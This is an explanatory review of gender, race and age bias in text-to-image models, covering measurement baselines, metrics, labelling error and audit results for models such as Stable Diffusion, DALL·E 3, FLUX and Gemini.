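# Gender, race and age bias in text-to-image models, and whether concept erasure can correct it

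## What is bias in an image generator, and how is it measured?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 or FLUX, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People use these models for advertising, illustration and games. They often type neutral prompts, which ask for a person without stating gender, race or age, such as "a photo of a doctor" or "a CEO". The model still has to depict someone, and over many pictures it tends to produce the same kind of person. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) notes that carpenters mostly appear as men and nurses as women. Researchers refer to this skew as bias and have proposed many remedies for it.

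Concept erasure, one of the candidates for correcting bias, is a family of methods that change a trained model, or the way it generates images, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a painter's style or nudity. Many of these methods redirect the unwanted concept to a replacement, called the anchor concept. For instance, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) redirected a painter's name to the word "art".

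### How a text-to-image model works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, developers take a captioned picture x₀, blend it with random noise ε, and train a neural network to estimate the noise from the blend. In the usual notation the blend at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ shrinks from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise) as t grows. Generation runs the other way. The program draws a canvas of pure random noise, the network estimates the noise in it, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the loop repeats until a clean picture remains. The original procedure took about a thousand steps. Later ones need as few as 20, according to Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*.

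A text encoder, a separate pre-trained network such as CLIP or T5, turns the prompt into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) calls the encoder the first entry point for bias. If the encoder's training on internet data has placed "doctor" close to "man", the skew is already present before image generation begins.

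The embedding then affects the picture through cross-attention layers, which Gandikota and colleagues describe as follows. For a word with embedding c, the network computes a key k = Wₖc and a value v = Wᵥc, where Wₖ and Wᵥ are matrices of learned numbers. It also computes a query q for each region of the unfinished picture. Multiplying queries by keys and normalising the result gives an attention map, A ∝ softmax(q kᵀ), which shows how relevant each word is to each region. The layer outputs A·v, so each region receives the words' values weighted by their relevance to it. With the prompt "a nurse", the region that will become a face receives the value for "nurse", and if training tied that word to women's faces, the face is more likely to be a woman's. Several erasure and debiasing methods work by rewriting Wₖ and Wᵥ.

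Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested two newer models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both use rectified flow, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries the noise to a picture along a nearly straight path. Both also process words and image regions together in joint attention layers. These differences from older models matter for editing the weights, but not for counting the people in the pictures.

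One more component affects the count directly. Guidance is a step at generation time that pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. The network makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt y and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = s(x, y) + w · [s(x, y) − s(x, ∅)]

The number w is the guidance scale. Replacing the empty prompt with an unwanted concept makes the same arithmetic push the output away from that concept. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the technique and described it as a trade-off between sample quality and diversity. Diversity includes the diversity of the people shown. Roos and colleagues trained small models on collections of digits and faces with a known skew, then varied w without changing the trained network. The output was less skewed than the training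 data at low values of w and more skewed at high values.

### One prompt, many pictures

Image generation starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt produces a different picture when the seed changes. A model's output distribution is the mix of images it produces when someone runs the same prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", many times with different seeds.

Distributional bias is a skew in how often groups appear across a model's images. One picture of a white man in his fifties at a boardroom table is weak evidence of bias, since a balanced model would also produce one now and then, but a hundred such pictures in a row are strong evidence. For the same reason, a repair has to change how often groups appear, not just how one picture looks.

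A single image can stereotype a person through clothes, posture, setting, expression, or who does what to whom. This is separate from how often a model shows each group. A model could show women in half its pictures of doctors and still put every one of those women in a subordinate pose. The survey by Smith and colleagues gives the example of the prompt "boy feeding woman", which tends to produce a woman feeding a boy, a reversal that is visible in just one picture.

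Distributional bias can be measured by counting, but this kind of stereotyping has to be rated, and raters can disagree sharply. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults, people and two vision-language models (programs that answer questions about pictures) scored the same images. Their scores correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, where the evidence is easy to see. For the other categories together, the correlation fell to 0.51 with one program and 0.60 with the other. Even in the race category, one image of a person driving a golf cart at a resort received an average score of 4.25 from people and zero from one of the programs.

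Smith and colleagues sort what the literature calls bias into six types.

| Type of bias | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some groups appear more often than others | A neutral occupation prompt yields mostly men |
| Stereotyping | Unprompted links between a group and a role, trait or setting | "A person stealing" yields a dark-skinned figure |
| Amplification | Proportions shift away from those in the training data | Fewer women among generated engineers than among engineers in the training images |
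| Composition | People in a scene fall into expected roles | "Boy feeding woman" comes out reversed |
| Censorship | Filters block or alter content about some identities | A system refuses "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" |
| Fidelity | Technical quality differs by group | A white torso with black limbs |

Representation bias is the distributional bias defined above. It is harder to separate from stereotyping than the table suggests, because both can be shown only over many runs. A single image of a dark-skinned thief proves as little as a single image of a male CEO. Bias amplification here means a skew in the output that is larger than the skew in a stated baseline, usually the training data. This is narrower than a shift "away from" the training data, which could include a shift towards balance.

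*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, adds two more distinctions. The first is between implicit bias, which is skew in the images a model produces from a neutral prompt, and explicit bias, which is a failure to follow an instruction, as when "a male nurse" yields a woman. The second comes from comparing pairs of flattering and unflattering prompts. If a model shows too many white people for both "rich" and "poor", the paper calls this ignorance, a default to the majority whatever the context. If it shows too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", the paper calls this discrimination. The paper attributes ignorance to scarce data and discrimination to learned associations. The output pattern alone cannot establish those causes, but it does separate two kinds of skew that an average would merge.

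In pictures of groups, bias can appear both across many pictures and within each one. If a model responds to "a group of nurses" with five women on one run and five men on the next, the genders balance over many runs, but each picture shows only one gender. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measure the two levels separately because they found that methods that apply one correction to a whole scene improve the overall balance by making the people within it more alike.

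### Three baselines

Researchers measure skew against three reference points. The first is equal shares, such as half women and half men, or a quarter for each of four racial groups. The second is real-world statistics, such as the share of women among working lawyers. The third is the training data, such as the share of women among the pictures of lawyers the model learned from.

The measured bias depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose women appear in 20% of the images a model generates for a profession, but make up 30% of the people in its training images for that profession and 40% of the people who work in it.

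| Baseline | Share of women in the baseline | Shortfall in the output | Shortfall as a fraction of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Workforce | 40% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Training images | 30% | 10 points | 0.33 |

Each row compares the same output with a different baseline, and the measured bias is three times as large, in percentage points, in the first row as in the last. Only the last row shows that the model made the skew in its training data worse. The 30-point gap between the output and equal shares has three parts of 10 points each: women are a minority in the profession, the training images show a smaller share of women than the profession has, and the model's output shows a smaller share still. A better model could remove the last part without changing the other two.

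Now suppose an engineer adjusts the model until 35% of the people it shows are women. Women are then over-represented by five percentage points relative to the training images, but under-represented by five points relative to the workforce and by fifteen relative to equal shares. The choice of baseline now affects the direction of the measured bias as well as its size.

Roos and colleagues warn about this when discussing the word "amplification". In a widely cited study, Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with real-world statistics. Such a comparison can show that the pictures exaggerate a stereotype relative to society, but not whether the model added to the skew in its training data or merely repeated it. The difference affects the choice of remedy, since added skew suggests changing the model or its settings, while repeated skew suggests changing how the training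 data is selected.

Each baseline has a practical problem. An equal share depends on how many groups the auditor recognises, so it is 20% with five racial groups and 25% with four. Real-world statistics depend on which population is chosen. Luo and colleagues take occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and general demographics from world population figures, and they describe both as practical proxies that should not serve as universal targets. No worldwide count exists for race, so Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, built one by assigning each country's whole population to a single racial group, with census corrections for mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. By that estimate, White people make up about 11% of the world's population. A model that matched the US population would be far from this baseline, but many American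 users would find images that matched it strange.

For years, the training data was the hardest baseline to obtain, because collections scraped from the web do not record who is in the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap by providing more than 276 million boxes around the people in one such collection, with labels for perceived gender and race. Automatic classifiers assigned the labels, so the baseline has its own errors. An auditor must also decide which training pictures count as pictures of "a lawyer", because real captions are longer and more specific than a test prompt.

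### The common measures

The simplest measure is a group's share of the images, p = n/N, where n is the number of images in which the group appears and N is the total. Roos and colleagues prefer a version of this measure, the probability ρ that an image fits the stereotype, arguing that anyone can interpret it.

Relative deviation compares the share with a desired one:

Δ = |desired − actual| / desired

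Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion produced only 6% women for the prompt "CEO". Against a target of 50%, that gives Δ = |0.50 − 0.06| / 0.50 = 0.88. A value of zero means that the output matches the target. With two groups and a 50-50 target, the highest possible value is 1, and both groups always get the same value. With any other target, the same gap gives each group a different value. In the invented example, with the workforce as the target, Δ is 0.50 for women (20% instead of 40%) and 0.33 for men (80% instead of 60%), though both shares are off by 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to state which group's Δ they are reporting.

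Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, average a similar quantity over many prompts. For each prompt they compute |men − women| / (men + women), which for the CEO example is (94 − 6)/100, again 0.88. Taking the absolute value keeps opposite biases from cancelling out in the average. For example, a model might show only women for "nurse" and "dancer" and only men for "doctor" and "engineer". Scoring men as +1 and women as −1 and averaging over all four professions would give zero, the same score as a model that shows equal numbers of men and women for each. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) uses this example to justify its own measure, which takes the share of the more common gender for each profession before averaging.

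Entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 1 bit for two equal groups, the maximum for two. It falls to 0.72 bits for a split of 20 to 80, 0.33 for 6 to 94, and 0 for a single group. It extends easily to many groups, and to combinations of groups such as "older Asian woman". However, entropy doesn't show which group is overrepresented, so 80% women and 20% women score the same. It is also highest when shares are equal, so anyone who treats more entropy as better has chosen equal shares as the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

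Divergences compare the whole output mix with a whole target mix, so they work with any baseline. Wei and colleagues use three of them. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the target share of group i and qᵢ is its share in the output. With two groups, it equals the plain gap in shares. Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ/qᵢ), grows large when a group in the target is nearly absent from the output and becomes infinite when the group never appears. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both mixes with their midpoint, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The choice of measure can change how large one gap looks relative to another. In the invented example, the total variation distances from equal shares, workforce and training data are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, while the Kullback-Leibler divergences are about 0.32, 0.15 and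 0.04 bits. The model is therefore three times as far from equal shares as from its training data by total variation distance, but about eight times as far by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Some scores look more reassuring than they should. Luo and colleagues treat the output mix and the target mix as vectors, take the cosine of the angle between them, and rescale it as ½(cosine + 1). Because shares are never negative, the cosine can't fall below zero, so the score can't fall below 0.5. A model that showed only men would still score 0.85 against a 50-50 target. The eight models in the benchmark score between 82 and 90 on a scale of 100, which would seem much better than it is to a reader who assumed that scores could go down to zero.

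Scoring gender, race and age separately can also miss groups that never appear. A model could show women in half its pictures and Black people in half its pictures without ever showing a Black woman. Detecting this requires counting the combinations. Wei and colleagues use two genders, four racial groups and three age bands, which make 24 combinations.

### Sampling error

All these measures are estimated from a finite number of images. If the true share is p, the share in N independent images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). With 100 images, that is 4 percentage points for p = 20% and 5 for p = 50%. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

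Roos and colleagues recommend the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 20 women in 100 images, it runs from about 13% to 29%. In the invented example, this narrowly excludes the 30% share of women in the training images, so 100 images would barely support a claim of amplification. Four women in 20 images are also 20%, but the interval runs from 6% to 44%, which includes women's share of both the training images and the workforce. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images.

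Published audits differ widely in how many images they generate. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 faces for each model and condition, Gandikota and colleagues 250 images per profession, Lyu and colleagues 20 per prompt, and Luo and colleagues eight. A few images per prompt can be enough for an average over thousands of prompts, and Luo and colleagues found that their overall scores hardly changed when they cut the eight images to one. But eight images give a very imprecise estimate for any single profession, with a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way.

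Small samples also inflate some bias scores. A perfectly balanced model will seldom produce exactly ten men and ten women in 20 images, and a measure that ignores direction counts every departure as bias. For such a model, the expected value of |men − women| / 20 is about 0.18, whereas an infinite sample would give 0. The larger gender's share of ten images averages 62%. Readers who expect a fair model to score 0 or 50% will therefore mistake a balanced model for a biased one.

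Measured bias also depends on the generation settings. Roos and colleagues varied only the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the share of men in its output for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. The wording of the prompt can matter much more. Gandikota and colleagues counted 50% men in 100 images for "person" and 88% in 100 images for "successful person".

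### Reading gender, race and age from a picture

An audit records perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race or age that a human or a classifier reads from the image, because a generated person has no gender identity, ancestry or date of birth. Four ways of assigning these labels are common. Human raters can judge the image by eye. CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared space, can be used to measure whether an image lies closer to "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". FairFace, a classifier trained on a racially varied set of real faces, first detects a face and then labels it. Vision-language models can be asked about the image directly. Roos and colleagues asked one of them "Is the person a male?" and kept only the images for which it answered yes or no.

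People agree well on gender in generated images but poorly on race. The two annotators who labelled 6,000 images for Lyu and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) studied figures made by OpenAI's Sora 2. Its coders agreed on gender every time, but on race in only 68% of cases, a kappa of 0.53. The researchers attributed this to the many ethnically ambiguous figures and dropped race from the analysis. For age, the coders agreed in 89% of cases, but kappa was only 0.38 because they put 88% of the figures at 20 to 30. This skew makes it hard to check whether people can judge age from the images, since two people who gave that label to 88% of the figures at random would agree about four times in five.

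Race is hard to measure partly because of the categories themselves. In a test with 19 raters, Wei and colleagues found that people identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They merged those three groups into "Others", which made the results more stable but hid differences between the groups. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compares the racial categories built into different face datasets. Agreement on which category a face belongs to was almost perfect for Korean faces (a kappa of 0.96) and Icelandic ones (0.94), but weak for Sardinian (0.49), Filipino (0.47) and Balochi faces (0.35). Faces get consistent labels only when they fit a stereotype of a race. Gandikota and colleagues judged automatic race labels too error-prone to use, so they supported their claim of improved racial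 diversity with example pictures instead of numbers.

Automatic readers vary a good deal. Luo and colleagues tested several on 1,000 generated images that ten annotators had labelled.

| Reader | Sex correct | Race correct | Age correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
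| InternVL, after extra training on FairFace data | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

The benchmark has only three age bands: up to 30, 31 to 60, and over 60. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so CLIP and MiniCPM-V-2 add almost no information about age. The bands are also too coarse to catch some skews, since a model that drew every manager as 32 would get the same result as one that drew every manager as 58. FairFace, which Wei and colleagues used, is also most accurate on gender, then race, then age, with accuracies of 97%, 90% and 73% on photographs of real people. Most of its age errors fall into a neighbouring band.

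A classifier that is accurate on clean portraits can still measure bias poorly. In the images that Lyu and colleagues collected, 12.48% showed no person, several people, or someone whose gender the annotators could not tell. CLIP assigns a gender to these images anyway. A stricter variant, which discards images when CLIP is unsure, correctly classified 98% of those it kept, but it discarded four-fifths of the usable images and overstated one model's bias by 27%. Programs that look for a face first did better, and Lyu and colleagues got within about 1% of the human result by combining a face detector, a filter for crowds and CLIP. Face detectors also make mistakes. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) includes a case in which FairFace picked out a face in the background of the photograph.

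The errors also fall unevenly on men and women. On the same images CLIP was right about 97% of the men and 90% of the women, FairFace about 99% and 88%, and the commercial service Face++ about 98% and 77%. If a reader is right about a fraction a of the women and b of the men, the share of women it reports is

reported share = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

When women are rare in the output, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, so a true share of 20% is measured as 20% by CLIP and 17% by Face++. When the output is balanced, they no longer do, and a true 50% is measured as 46% by CLIP, 45% by FairFace and 39% by Face++. The classifiers are therefore least reliable where a debiasing method has succeeded. A method that uses such a classifier to guide debiasing will inherit its error. Gandikota and colleagues adjusted their model until it produced the desired ratio as measured by CLIP, then used CLIP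 again to evaluate the result. At the error rates above, a model tuned to 50% women by CLIP's measurement would actually produce about 54%.

The choice of scoring method can reverse which of two models ranks as more biased. In *Ethical-Lens*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2024) scored the same models for gender imbalance with GPT-4V, a vision-language model, and with the procedure of the existing HEIM benchmark. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was more skewed than version 2.0 when scored with GPT-4V (0.78 against 0.67), but less skewed when scored with HEIM's procedure (0.56 against 0.62).

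Nearly all of this work treats gender as two categories. Wei and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that it measures only how often the pictures carry male or female visual codes, not anyone's identity. That is a reasonable defence, but this kind of audit cannot detect whether non-binary people ever appear. Gandikota and colleagues add that editing a model towards a non-binary "look" would risk creating a new stereotype.

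### Measuring bias and judging fairness

Smith and colleagues use "bias" for a measured skew or gap and "fairness" for a judgement against a norm, so these numbers alone can't show that a model is unfair. They find three norms in the literature. Demographic parity requires equal shares for each group, proportional representation requires shares that match real-world statistics, and performance parity requires the model to draw every group equally well, whatever the mix. The first two norms use a baseline as a target for the shares a model should produce. Researchers compare a model's output with its training data to work out where a bias comes from, but they hardly ever use the training data as a target.

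In their view, a fairness claim needs both a target and a rule for deciding whether a model is close enough to it. They use the term "target fairness" for work that reports the distance from an ideal without setting an acceptable distance. "Threshold fairness" adds a tolerance and a decision rule, ideally one that allows for sampling error and mistaken labels. They found that target fairness is common and threshold fairness is rare, so papers can present any reduction in a gap as fairness achieved. They also object that authors mostly don't defend the 50-50 target. Adding a tolerance doesn't fix this, because the target itself may be wrong and measurement can't determine which mix is right.

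When a tolerance is specified, it can be smaller than the measurement error. Gandikota and colleagues' editing procedure treats a profession as finished once each group's share of the images is within five percentage points of its target. Distinguishing 50% from 45% with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 images per profession. A classifier with error rates as uneven as Face++'s would place a perfectly balanced model more than ten points off target, no matter how many images it classified.

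## How skewed are generated images by gender, race and age?

Early audits found that the image generators of 2022 showed mostly men and white people in professional jobs. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of ten occupations, generated with prompts such as "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". Automatic classification labelled 99% of the software developers as white, although only 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. Every flight attendant looked female, although women are only a slight majority of the real workforce. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) covered 150 occupations and again found mostly men and white people, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). Another early audit, which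 Smith and colleagues cite, compared images of 43 occupations with US workforce statistics and found that only eight came within five percentage points of them.

Developers have since replaced these models. The newer ones are not reliably more balanced, though they no longer all favour men.

### Gender

Gupta and Brown prompted four versions of Stable Diffusion with the same 20 occupations, each worded five ways, such as "a headshot of a nurse". They labelled the 8,000 images with DeepFace, an open-source face classifier. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from SD 3 Medium, the newest of the four.

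The drop in the share of men from SDXL to SD 3 Medium comes almost entirely from the ten jobs that the researchers classed as historically female, where it fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the ten historically male jobs it barely changed, from 96.5% to 95.0%, and pilots were 98% male, more than in any earlier version. SD 3 Medium is closer to the US workforce than SDXL, but it also separates historically male jobs from historically female ones more sharply. Its average occupation is 29.1 points away from an even split, which is no better than version 1.5's 28.9.

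*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. It reported that general-purpose models were becoming less biased, but its prompts were for 100 random objects, not people. Its bias scores rise when images contain things the prompt did not mention, lack things it did mention, or keep repeating the same extras. A model could therefore improve on all three measures without becoming less skewed by gender, race or age.

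Commercial models from different companies can skew towards different genders. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four near-synonymous prompts, and DeepFace labelled the images. Gemini showed women in 93.7% of its images, while GPT Image showed men in 70.6%.

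| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images per cell, chance cannot explain the gap between the prompts "a human being" and "someone". Balestrio suggests that OpenAI's model associates "someone" with women, but did not test this.

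None of these prompts names a job, and a job title can override a model's default. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) generated ten images for each of five roles with each of five models, and people labelled the results. Imagen 4, another Google model, produced ten male software engineers, ten female nurses, ten female teachers and an even split of CEOs. Gemini's image model, which defaults to women, could follow the same pattern when a prompt names a job. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1, an earlier version of OpenAI's model than the one Balestrio used, with 20 images for each of five jobs. Men made up all of the construction workers, 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners and 35% of the nurses. These shares are somewhat lower than Stable Diffusion's for the same jobs, but each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points.

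DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 model, often reverses gender stereotypes. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 28 prompts, and one researcher labelled them. Women made up 76% of the people in a corporate meeting, 75% of the musicians, 59% of the golfers and 58% of the surfers. Doctors were close to even, at 53% women. In the test by Raza and colleagues, seven of ten CEOs and nine of ten athletes were women, but only three of ten nurses were.

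The reversal did not extend to every stereotype. In the images that Cordero and colleagues collected, women were 77% of the people shopping and 72% of the "affectionate" people, while men were 94% of the criminals and all of the "corrupt" people. The paper's figure of 89% women among mechanics is unreliable because the rows for mechanics and maids contain identical numbers for gender and race, probably through a copying error.

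OpenAI's software rewrites prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, which may explain the reversals. Hammad and Sowah (2025) noticed the rewriting during their test for *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. DALL·E 3 favoured women in that test, SDXL and Stable Cascade favoured men, and Meta's Emu was more balanced.

Gender skew also differs between FLUX and Midjourney. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested five models on 151 occupations in English and German, and labelled 21,140 images with FairFace. DALL·E 3 produced about as many women as men, FLUX.1-dev produced more women than men, and Midjourney v6.1, SD 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 each produced more than 55% men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a stronger skew for Midjourney, with men in 73.9% of 134 images covering 67 occupations.

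A model can generate similar numbers of men and women overall but still divide them sharply by job. In the combined results for the five models that Klassert and colleagues tested, English prompts produced 86% men in construction and maintenance, 74% in technical and engineering jobs, and 28% in healthcare and social services. In the smaller test by Raza and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev produced slightly more women than men overall, but no women among its software engineers and no men among its nurses. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) hand-coded Ideogram 1.0's images for 85 occupations and found 53% women, which they call balanced. Women were 98% of the people shown in jobs where over 90% of workers in Finland are women, and 8% in jobs where less than 10% are. Ideogram's images are close to the workforce baseline, so in most jobs they are far from an equal split.

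Generated images also follow conventional gender roles outside work. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which covers everyday activities, found that images of daily housework showed mostly women and images of people dealing with rubbish showed mostly men. SD 3.5 Large and FLUX Schnell showed more men doing chores than the other models did.

The main counts from neutral prompts are as follows.

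| Audit | Models | Prompts | Images | Labelled by | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL, 3 Medium | 20 jobs, 5 wordings | 8,000 | DeepFace | 77%, 77%, 81%, 70% | 57%, 57%, 61%, 62% |
| Klassert and colleagues | DALL·E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Midjourney v6.1, SD 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 | 151 jobs, 2 languages | 21,140 | FairFace | About half (DALL·E 3), under half (FLUX), over 55% (others) | 43% to 91% in English |
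| Balestrio | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT Image 1.5 | 4 words for a person | 3,200 | DeepFace | 6%, 71% | 96%, 97% |
| Cordero and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 28 jobs, activities and traits | 2,800 | One person | 48% | 47% |
| Leppälampi and colleagues | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, Ideogram 1.0 | 85 jobs | 602 | Researchers | 87%, 47% | Not counted |
| Raza and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev, SDXL Turbo, Grok-2 | 5 jobs | 250 | Four annotators | 36% (DALL·E 3) to 60% (SDXL Turbo, Grok-2) | 4% (DALL·E 3) to 76% (FLUX) |

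### Race

Nearly all the models show more White people than any other group, and newer versions have not changed this. In the images that Gupta and Brown generated, the White share rose slightly over four generations of Stable Diffusion, from 56.7% to 62.0%. About 10% of the people looked Black and 0.7% looked Indian, although India has more than a sixth of the world's population. Cordero and colleagues put the White share of the population at 60% to 72% in the US and about 15% worldwide, so a share of about 60% in generated images roughly matches the US but is four times the world figure.

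The newer commercial models have much more uniform defaults. Balestrio found that about 96% of the people in the Gemini and GPT Image pictures looked White. Gemini produced no Black people in 1,600 images, and GPT Image produced 38. These figures don't prove that models have become whiter since Stable Diffusion, because "a person" and "a construction worker" are different requests. Balestrio also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting, and found that the people in Gemini's pictures had noticeably darker skin than those in GPT Image's, nearly 90% of whom fell into the two palest of six skin types. The label "White" doesn't capture this difference, though makeup and warm colouring in Gemini's pictures of women may have contributed to it.

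Language matters as well. Klassert and colleagues found the following shares of White faces.

| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| SD 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

A prompt in German may reasonably suggest a German setting, but SD 3 Medium's shift leaves almost no room for anyone who isn't White.

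In early Stable Diffusion, race varied with social status. Bianchi and colleagues found that it generated software developers with pale skin and housekeepers with darker skin, and that the prompts "a thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces. Newer models seem to default to White people for most jobs. Across the five models that Klassert and colleagues tested, the White share stayed between 73% and 79% in all six job sectors. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that the racial mix differed between high-income and low-income jobs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while FLUX.1 generated mostly White people for both. The newer pattern is closer to what Luo and colleagues call ignorance, a default to the majority whatever the context, than to what they call discrimination, though it still leaves other groups out.

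DALL·E 3 again differed from the other models. Fewer than half of the people in its images looked White to Cordero and colleagues, but the White share rose to 93% for "corrupt" and 92% for "unethical". Only 5% of the criminals looked Black, about 21 percentage points below the real-world figure the researchers used, and none of the waiters looked Latino. The researchers suspect that OpenAI built the system to avoid the most harmful racial stereotypes, which would fit the results for criminals. The absence of Latino waiters is weaker evidence, because one person assigned all the labels and people often confuse Latino faces with other groups.

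### Age

Researchers have studied age less than gender or race, and their age labels are the least reliable. The available evidence suggests that models generate young adults by default. By DeepFace's estimates, the people in Balestrio's images had a mean age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image, and few from either model were children or old people.

Prompts for higher-status jobs tend to produce older people, but not in every model. Leppälampi and colleagues saw wrinkles on 38 of 43 professors generated by Ideogram and on none of 38 students. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* classes 52% of the people FLUX.1 generated for high-income jobs as seniors, compared with 33% for low-income jobs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated a larger share of seniors for low-income jobs than for high-income ones.

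The most consistent finding is that models show women as younger than men in the same job. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender word, such as "a man working as a lawyer" and "a woman working as a lawyer". Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so any difference between them came from that word. The researchers generated 50 pairs for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ, and used a classifier to estimate the ages. On average, the women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model. The mean gap ranged from 1.8 years in the least affected model to 9.1 years in PixArt-Σ, which made female janitors look almost 24 years younger than male ones.

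In three of the four models, the age gap between women and men widened as the job's pay rose, so women in jobs such as law and medicine looked especially young. A smaller gap appeared in plain portraits when the prompt named no job. The models also tended to show men working and women posing for the camera, but only when the prompt named a job.

An age classifier might read makeup or smooth skin as youth, which would inflate the gap. Leppälampi and colleagues looked for visible signs of ageing instead and also found that the women looked younger than the men. In Ideogram's images, 45% of the men and 19% of the women had wrinkles or grey hair. In DALL·E 3's images, 22% of the men and one of the 39 women did. Four of the 192 women from both systems had grey hair. Real women may be more likely than men to dye their hair, which is a weakness of this method, but the two methods have different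 flaws and agree on the direction of the gap.

Neither study compares the images with the real ages of men and women in each job. Women could really be younger than men in professions they entered in large numbers only recently, which could explain part of the gap there but not in plain portraits.

### Combinations of attributes

In Ideogram's output women slightly outnumbered men, but most of the older people were men.

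The gender skew also varies by race. Among the White people in the DALL·E 3 images that Cordero and colleagues labelled, men outnumbered women by 822 to 466. Women were the majority in every other racial group, and more than twice as numerous as men among Asian and Latino people. The prompts "criminal", "corrupt", "dishonest" and "unethical" explain much of the excess of White men, because together they produced roughly 300 White men and hardly any White women. Without those four prompts, the numbers of White men and women would be much closer, but women would still outnumber men in the other groups.

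Some models produced only one kind of person for certain jobs. In the test by Raza and colleagues, all of SDXL Turbo's athletes were Black men, while all of Imagen 4's software engineers were White men and all its nurses were Asian women. These racial figures exclude the few people who did not look Asian, Black or White. Ten images can reveal a default this extreme but not much else, because even a perfectly balanced model would leave out most of Wei and colleagues' 24 demographic combinations. In 100 images from a balanced model, each combination would appear about four times on average.

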